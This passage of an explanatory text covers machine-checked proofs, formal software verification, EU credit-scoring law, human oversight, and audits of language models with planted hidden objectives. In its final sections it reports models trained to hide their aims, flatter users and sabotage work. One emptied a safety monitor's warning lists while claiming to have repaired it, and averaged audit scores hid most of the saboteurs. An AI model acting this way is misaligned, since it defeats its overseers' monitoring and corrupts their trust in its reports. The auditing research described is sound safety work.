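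Leike suggests working around the lack of good judgment by having AI systems try many research ideas, including ones an experienced researcher would dismiss, and then repeat the most interesting experiments several times. This replaces some decisions about what is promising with evidence about what worked. It helps less when an experiment would take too long or when the disagreement is about what its result means.

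It is also hard to tell whether a critic is worth listening to without an answer key. The first condition Elasky and colleagues identified was that the critic should be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They could measure this because their programming problems and puzzles had known answers. For research proposals, the nearest substitute is to compare the critic's choices with those of experts, who may be wrong.

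An expert choosing between two proposals for alignment research would therefore have little reason to defer to a model's preference. A critic could still help by pointing to something specific, such as a missing control group, that the expert can confirm without relying on the critic's preference.

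## Mathematical proofs checked by machine

Mathematics has an advantage over most other research because a computer can check every step of a proof if somebody writes the proof precisely enough. This matters more now that AI systems produce proofs faster than people can read them.

### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). An average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

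People check proofs much more slowly. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Most papers are easier, but at one week each, the 722 papers would take one specialist about 14 years. No one person could check them all, because each paper needs a referee who knows its subject. Even before AI, no mathematician could verify every result, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

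A campaign group of professional mathematicians complained the next day that nobody had asked for this work and that releasing over 700 papers at once was a display of power rather than scholarship. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that the prominent mathematician Terence Tao shared the group's statement.

Also on 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

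About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. None of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean. That alone is weak evidence that the code protects against errors. A single mistake led to all three withdrawals, and more than half of the papers had no code, so the mistake was likely to occur in papers without code even if the code gave no protection. The way Lean checks a proof is a much better reason for confidence.

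### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2*k* and 2*m*. Their sum is 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which is even. In a formal proof, this equation has to follow from a rule, in this case *xy* + *xz* = *x*(*y* + *z*). Lean substitutes 2, *k* and *m* for *x*, *y* and *z*, and compares the result with the equation. If the author had written 2(*k* − *m*) by mistake, the two would not match and Lean would reject the proof. A long proof may need millions of such comparisons, but none of them requires mathematical insight.

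A small program called the kernel does this checking. It checks every step, unlike a person who samples a few. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) explains that much larger programs, including AI models, can help write the proof, but nobody has to trust them because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The reader doesn't have to follow the argument or know who wrote it.

The kernel may have bugs, and Lean has already had one that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. Programmers have therefore written other kernels to check the same proofs. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists four kernels, written in three programming languages. If one accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug, so a false proof would go unnoticed only if all of them accepted it.

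### What a reader of Fermat's Last Theorem must still check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement means what the mathematician intended. A person has to judge that, as the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* point out.

For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that if *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. The Xena post gives a formal version that looks right but refers to "natural numbers" instead of positive whole numbers. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

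That mistake is fairly harmless, because the kernel would reject any attempt to prove a false statement. A more dangerous mistake is to state something true but much easier to prove than the real theorem. The table shows several ways a file could appear to prove Fermat's Last Theorem without proving it.

| What the file contains | Can a proof pass the kernel? | What the proof would establish |
|---|---|---|
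| *a*, *b* and *c* may be zero | No | Nothing, since the statement is false |
| *a*, *b* and *c* are positive, but *n* is always 3 | Yes | One case, known since the eighteenth century |
| The file redefines *a*ⁿ to equal 1 for all numbers | Yes | That 1 + 1 does not equal 1 |
| The file adds the theorem itself as an axiom | Yes | Nothing, since the proof assumes its conclusion |
| *a*, *b* and *c* are positive, *n* is at least 3, and the definitions and axioms are standard | Yes | Fermat's Last Theorem |

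A reader therefore has to check the statement, the definitions behind it, and the axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. The axioms are the easiest to check, because Lean can list every one that a proof uses.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written in Lean in 11 days. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) confirms that the final statement requires positive numbers and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Some of the proof's intermediate results are narrower than those in the published papers or use different definitions. These differences don't weaken the proof, but they matter to anyone who wants to reuse the intermediate results.

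A tool called Comparator automates part of the checking. A person writes the statement in one file and the AI writes its proof in another. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator confirms that the proof is of that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. The person then doesn't need to read the AI's file, however long it is.

This works less well if the AI also has to fill in a definition. Suppose the task is to supply an answer, "true" or "false", and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when the answer is true. If the rules let the AI enter any statement as its answer, it could enter the Riemann hypothesis and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator's developers warn on Reservoir that a person has to watch for such tricks.

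For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had done all these checks by mid-November, though the Xena post gives no reason to expect failures. The post counts 290 results with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an online guide to part of the release, could still mislead readers because it puts a "Lean" badge on any group of papers that has a formalization.

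Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project, tried to check it, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until he had seen it pass, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard was then able to run the check himself instead of taking Anthropic's word for the result, but he needed Anthropic's hardware to do it.

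### A proof too long for anyone to referee

Human mathematicians also write proofs that nobody can check completely. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that its staff had directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

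The agents found many problems in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but 34 required a noteworthy departure from the published argument. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. The formal version proves the theorem by another route, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in an accompanying paper, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Experts had relied on the classification for decades, so the machine check caught errors that referees and readers had missed or left uncorrected.

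Finding out exactly what Axiom proved still takes a lot of reading. The classification includes 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups, and Lean's main library, which human experts have checked carefully, doesn't yet define most of them. Axiom's statement instead relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. If a specialist could check 100 lines an hour, checking all the definitions would take about 56 hours, which is a long time but far more realistic than refereeing 15,000 pages.

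The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passed. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, had described some other group by mistake, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and the kernel would have rejected any proof of it. But a definition that was too broad could go undetected, because the list would include extra groups and could still contain every finite simple group.

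Better libraries should make this easier. In November 2026 Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026), each formal definition and theorem links to the matching passage in the original text. A reader can compare the two, and once experts have checked a definition, other proofs can reuse it.

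### Programs that cannot crash

Programmers can use proof assistants to check software in the same way. They write a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and prove that the program meets it. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), this used to take years of expert work, which was too much for most projects. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.

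Fuzz tests run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that the programs would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. An input of that size contains over 500 million bits, so there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, too many to test. While doing this, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

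A formal proof can show that something never happens, but only as the specification states it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 places where fuzz tests feed data into the libraries, and assume that the computer behaves like a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of processor, for which the same library compiles to different machine code.

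A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. This omission is easy to notice, but the specification of a payment system or a web browser could leave out hundreds of requirements.

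Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the main difficulty. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying this, but the sorting example supports them. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, and nobody reads the specification, the user is again taking the AI's word that the program does what it should. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but is not reassured by the label "formally verified" alone, since systems with that label can still have bugs.

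Some specifications come from outside the project. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a program for compressing data, conforms to a published technical standard. Engineers had agreed on that standard long before, so Claude could not choose an easier specification, but somebody still had to translate the standard into formal language correctly.

### Decisions that nobody can specify

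Machine checking nearly removes the complexity barrier for proofs. People can now rely on an argument of 43 million lines that none of them could read in a lifetime. They still have to understand the statement and its definitions, which may take a specialist several days. Someone without training, like the loan officer Joel, could check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem but not the definition of the Monster. People also learn from a machine check that a theorem is true, but not why. The mathematicians who protested against OpenAI's release want human understanding to remain the aim of their subject.

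The method is much less widely applicable outside mathematics and software, because most decisions have no formal specification. Joel's bank could ask for a proof that changing only an applicant's postcode never changes the model's decision, which is precise enough for a computer to check. But the model might still treat people from a poor district unfairly by relying on something associated with living there, such as where they shop. To rule that out, the bank would have to define unfair treatment, and people disagree about what counts.

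In medicine, programmers could prove that software for classifying heart sounds never crashes, but they can't write down a formula that separates every normal heartbeat from every abnormal one, which is why they train a model on examples. In public policy, officials would have to agree on how to weigh a shorter commute for one group against a higher fare for another before anyone could prove that a transit plan was best.

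Even with a perfect specification, someone would still have to check the facts. A computer could prove that a refusal follows from the bank's rules and the information in the applicant's file. If the file lists a debt she has already repaid, the proof is still valid, but the bank has refused her because of a mistake.

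## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

A refused applicant can correct a mistake in her file only if she knows what the file contains and how the company used it. European privacy law gives people a right to have many automated decisions explained. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what such an explanation must contain, in a case that began with a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

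### A good score and a refusal

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give or renew a contract to a customer known in court as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that she was not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and CK asked for it.

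According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with her being refused a phone contract for €10 a month. The agency would not say more because it considered its algorithm a trade secret. Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), concluded that the agency's information was very probably false.

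CK therefore faced an information asymmetry like Marta's, and she also had reason to doubt the little information she had received. In 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had broken the law, but the agency disclosed nothing further. The city office responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that CK already had enough information. When she challenged that decision, the Vienna court had to specify what the agency owed her, so it appointed an expert.

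The expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which that value stays the same. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The list matters because an applicant cannot confirm a formula from her own score alone. Suppose an agency gives 8 points for each year at the current address (up to 40), 30 points for never missing a payment, and one point for each year of age above 18 (up to 30). An applicant aged 26 who has lived at her address for a year and has never missed a payment gets 8 + 30 + 8 = 46. The agency could falsely tell her that it gave her 23 points for her address and 23 for her payments, which also adds up to 46. If she could see the data and scores of ten other applicants,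 the false formula would probably give the wrong score for most of them. But those applicants have a right to privacy, so the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether a judge could look at the list instead.

### What the agency has to explain

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and has to show her which of her data the agency used. The agency has to give one even if the system is complex. If the score it reported to her differed from the assessment behind the refusal, it also has to explain why.

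Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because the CJEU considered neither concise and intelligible. A customer who received only the formula would, like Joel, have all the information and no way to use it. However, a statistician working for her could do more with the formula than with a plain summary, and the judgment does not guarantee her both.

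The CJEU suggested that an agency could explain a score by telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. The table shows this for the invented formula above, with a pass mark of 60.

| Change to the applicant's data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | Refused |
| One more year at her address | 54 | Refused |
| Two more years at her address | 62 | Accepted |
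| 14 years older | 60 | Accepted |

Joel could understand this table in a minute. But if an agency mentioned only the address, its explanation would be true and still hide that a 40-year-old with the same record would have passed. The applicant might have accepted the rule about addresses but objected to the one about age.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to check that it is true. The CJEU did not require the expert's list. It pointed out that she can get a copy of her data to check for mistakes. However, the copy doesn't show her whether the agency described its method honestly.

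### Secrets that only the judge sees

Austrian law had normally denied people access to their data when access would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exception. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see.

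EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. In lawsuits about stolen trade secrets, judges can limit access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. They can also publish a version of the judgment with the secrets removed. The Vienna court had these rules in mind when it asked whether it could examine the agency's secrets in private.

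This arrangement gives the information to an evaluator who has no stake in the score and can compel the agency to cooperate. CK still can't judge the score for herself, because she has to trust the official who examined the information. That official may also find it too complex to assess without help, as the Vienna court did when it needed an expert.

### After the ruling

Two weeks later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned the financial industry that a generic description of a scoring method would probably not be enough. The explanation has to be about the individual customer, and companies that don't provide one risk a fine.

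PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to a complaint another customer had made almost six and a half years earlier, in December 2018. Judging by the date of its merger, the credit agency was probably the same one. It had claimed to have no specific scores for the customer, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent scores to other companies in 2016 and 2018. The agency also claimed secrecy, but never showed the judges the information it said was secret, although they asked repeatedly. The court gave it four weeks to provide an explanation.

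In a September decision about another agency, KSV1870, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found the automated score itself unlawful. The privacy group noyb, which represented the customer, says that an energy company automatically refused them a contract because of the score, and that KSV1870 must now explain the decision in understandable terms.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited the right. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court found that a poor score could lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, and ordered the credit agency to explain its logic. The higher court overturned that ruling in June 2026 because it was not enough that the score could have led to a decision against him; nobody had established that it did.

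This is a sensible reading of a law about decisions, but it burdens the person with the least information. If an online shop doesn't offer a customer the option to pay by invoice, the customer may never learn that a score was the reason. A German court, the LG Bayreuth, has taken an approach that is easier on customers. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), it presumes that a company that pays for an agency's scores relied heavily on them in its decision, unless someone proves otherwise.

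On the same day in June 2026, the Austrian court also ruled that general economic statistics used in a score are not the customer's personal data, so customers cannot demand them under the general right to see their data. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) reports that the court did not decide whether the agency must disclose them when it explains its logic.

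### The overseer in the AI Act

The GDPR's strictest rules apply to decisions made solely by automated means. Many companies have a person confirm the machine's recommendation, and the EU's AI Act relies on such people as a safeguard. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and overrule or stop the system.

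Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. If Marta confirms a refusal that seriously affects an applicant, the applicant can ask the bank to explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so someone in CK's position would still use the GDPR.

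These rules were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

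Article 14 moves to these dates. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so its original date may still stand. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a refused borrower probably can't count on it before December 2027.

### Whether the overseer protects anyone

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies can then make matters worse, because an agency may adopt a flawed system it might otherwise have rejected, on the assumption that a person will catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

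An Austrian case shows how human oversight can affect a system's legal position. In September 2025 a court ruled that the public employment service's tool for scoring job seekers' prospects complies with the GDPR, and confirmed that the service's advisers keep full authority over decisions, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025). If advisers weigh each case, that is a good reason to treat the tool differently from one that decides alone. If they usually follow the score, their authority protects the agency more than the job seeker. Finding out which is true requires evidence of what advisers do, as well as what the rules allow.

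Experiments give some support to Green's doubts. In Green and Yiling Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), people recruited online used risk scores to make predictions about borrowers and criminal defendants. They could not tell how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were, and did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm to its performance. However, the participants were not professionals, and their answers did not affect any real borrower.

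In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with an AI's advice. They followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

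Even a conscientious overseer would find discrimination hard to see. Suppose a system approves 60% of men and 50% of equally qualified women. A loan officer who reviews 20 of each would see about 12 men and 10 women approved, a gap that could easily be due to chance. She would need to compare nearly 400 of each for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The bank has those records and could run the comparison in an afternoon, but the loan officer sees only her own cases, and a right to overrule individual decisions doesn't give her access to the rest.

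Defenders of human oversight can point to a case where it worked. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at an American child-abuse hotline who used a risk score to decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though overruling a score sometimes required a supervisor's approval. The staff were experienced and were making real decisions, and they could use the caller's account and the family's records to reach a judgment independently of the score.

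Defenders can also reply that Article 14 makes the system's designers responsible for enabling human oversight, and that the Act separately requires testing and good data. A person can also learn facts that aren't in any file, such as that the applicant missed a payment while in hospital.

Green would still let people take part in decisions, but wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed overseers can do the job, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before adopting the system. The hotline study suggests that some overseers would pass such a test, while the lending and hiring experiment suggests that others would fail. Article 14 doesn't itself require anyone to test overseers this way.

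### Scores simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid much of this trouble by using models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues against building a complicated model and then a second one to explain it. If the second model always matched the first, nobody would need the first. If it matches for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for one in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether she is among them.

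One of Rudin's examples is a short set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula used in American courts. Anyone can apply them by hand, see that they treat young men differently from young women, and argue about whether a court should do that.

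Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data such as payment histories, where each entry has a clear meaning. When many models predict about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, a team that included Rudin built a readable model that performed about as well as the black-box models.

Other evidence suggests that readable models can be less accurate. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data. Several complex methods predicted better than logistic regression, the industry's standard method, which adds up weighted factors. This doesn't refute Rudin, because a carefully built readable model may beat ordinary logistic regression. But if a lender makes a million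 decisions a year, even one more percentage point of accuracy means 10,000 more correct decisions, some of them about applicants who deserved a loan.

Germany is now trying a readable credit score on a large scale. On 17 March 2026, its largest credit agency, SCHUFA, cut the number of factors in its score from about 250 to 12, according to *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026). A few months earlier, a Wiesbaden court had ordered the agency to give one customer an individual explanation of their score. SCHUFA describes the new score, which runs from 100 to 999 points, as the world's first completely transparent credit score.

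Customers can look up their data for free and add up the points themselves. Someone who has never defaulted gets 264 points for that factor, while someone who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. A customer can therefore work out that a default she settled two years ago still lowers her score by 112 points, without going to court to get the formula.

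SCHUFA says the new score still predicts well and that its corporate customers' tests confirm this. Both SCHUFA and these customers have an interest in the result. About a quarter of the companies that used the older industry-specific scores had switched by March 2026. This is weak evidence either way, because banks need their regulator's approval before switching and the older scores remain available until the end of 2028.

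Some people still doubt that the score is fair, even though it is readable. SCHUFA expected 9% of people to move to a better class and 8% to a worse one. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) describes complaints from people whose rating fell although their finances had not changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified. These people can see how the points add up but may disagree with how many points each factor earns.

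People may also overlook mistakes in a model whose workings they can see. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Seeing a simple model's workings helped people predict its estimates, but not know when to follow them. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

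Joel could recalculate a SCHUFA score in his ten minutes and catch a wrong entry or a faulty sum. But to check whether the points for the age of someone's oldest credit card are justified, he would need to know which customers later repaid their debts, and SCHUFA and the lenders hold those records.

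## A blind audit of a model with a planted objective

Finding out whether a large language model has learned an aim its developers didn't intend takes an investigation, because nobody can read a model the way Joel could read a SCHUFA score. An audit is an examination of an AI system or its maker by a party that did not build it. Auditors who find nothing can't easily tell whether the system is sound or they missed something. Researchers therefore test auditing methods in games where one team plants a flaw in a model and other people try to find it.

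### Four teams and one hidden aim

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about the odd preferences of reward models, the models that score answers during RLHF. They then taught it to satisfy those preferences, even when this made its answers worse for the user, and not to admit this. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how Anthropic had trained it.

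Three teams received the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the planted objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

The successful teams searched the training data, studied the model's internal activity and tried to provoke revealing answers. The data included the documents about reward models, which were an unusually good clue. Anthropic later had AI agents replay the game, and the most important tools were again those for searching the training data and reading internal activity, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

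Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so either could have made the difference, and it may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

### What an auditor is allowed to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access.

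| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to the auditor's own queries | Standard tests and attempts to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | More efficient searches for inputs that cause failures |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Studying how the model reaches an answer, and bringing out abilities it doesn't normally show |
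| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the maker's own test results | Tracing a problem to its cause, and testing what the maker didn't |

White-box access includes everything in the two rows above it, but outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor could have all of a model's weights without knowing what data its maker used, or know the data without having the weights. The three successful teams had white-box access and an important part of outside-the-box access.

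Queries can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. A model that misbehaves in one conversation out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of showing no misbehavior in 1,000 randomly chosen test conversations. An auditor who sees none in that test can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows nearly 3,000 incidents in a million conversations. That bound also assumes that users' conversations resemble the test. If the model misbehaves only with certain users, an auditor who never poses as one of them won't see it.

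White-box access can provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit the user's politics. With queries alone, she can only compare many answers and look for a pattern, but with white-box access she can test whether a classifier can identify the user as conservative or liberal from the model's internal activity. If no classifier can, the model probably isn't using that information. But a classifier may also fail because it is too crude, as Wen and colleagues' probe for misleading programs may have been.

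Developers worry that auditors with this much access could leak their models, much as the Austrian credit agency worried about its formula. Casper and colleagues suggest running the auditors' programs on the developer's computers so that nobody can copy the weights, or having auditors work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Confidentiality contracts like those in financial auditing would add legal protection.

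### Audits run by AI agents

Unlike people, AI agents can repeat an auditing game without remembering the answer, so researchers can run the same audit many times and measure how much each tool helps. In Anthropic's replay of the 2025 game, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and agents often fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

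If ten agents worked independently and each had a 13% chance of finding the planted objective, at least one would find it 75% of the time. Pooling their results would still be hard, because someone would have to recognize the right answer among ten reports.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from sample conversations showing it. All received further training not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

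The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the extra tools.

| Extra tool | Uses internal activity? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| The model continues a reply that someone else began | No | 51.6% |
| Records of another AI agent's test conversations | No | 30.9% |
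| Researchers shift the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools didn't help. The agent often didn't use them, or used them badly.

These results seem to contradict Casper and colleagues, because the best tools needed no access to the model's internals. White-box tools did help with some models. In one set of 16 runs, the agent found a bias against AI regulation once by chatting, but eight times with a tool that picks out themes in the model's internal activity. However, with two of the query-based tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs.

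The white-box tools also produced many false leads. Models shifted towards honesty often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The test therefore measures how well a fairly weak agent could use the tools available in early 2026. A person or a stronger agent might ignore more of the false leads.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against admissions. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

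The agent also missed behaviours that were in plain view. One model grew drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. The records described this directly, but the agent took it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent could easily check the right hypothesis once it had it, but struggled to think of it. An auditor has to search for a fault without knowing what kind it is, so she lacks the advantage Joel has when he checks a finished sudoku.

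### Three saboteurs and two ordinary models

Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so the test couldn't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions that had no such training. An AI agent then held about 2,100 test conversations, using the same settings as Anthropic's audits of new models. Samuel Bowman, who had led the sandwiching experiment, had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the results.

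The auditor classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. Some of the evidence was blatant. When a user asked one model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, the model emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem.

The AI agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but this evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of them. Suppose 10 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 2. The average is 2.04, which nobody would distinguish from the average of a model that always scores 2. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

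AI searched through more material than a person could read, and a person confirmed the worst of it, which is the division of labour Leike had hoped for with critics. But the experiment was easy in one important respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. It also had only one auditor and five models, too few to show much about how reliable such audits are.

### A theft that the cameras do not show

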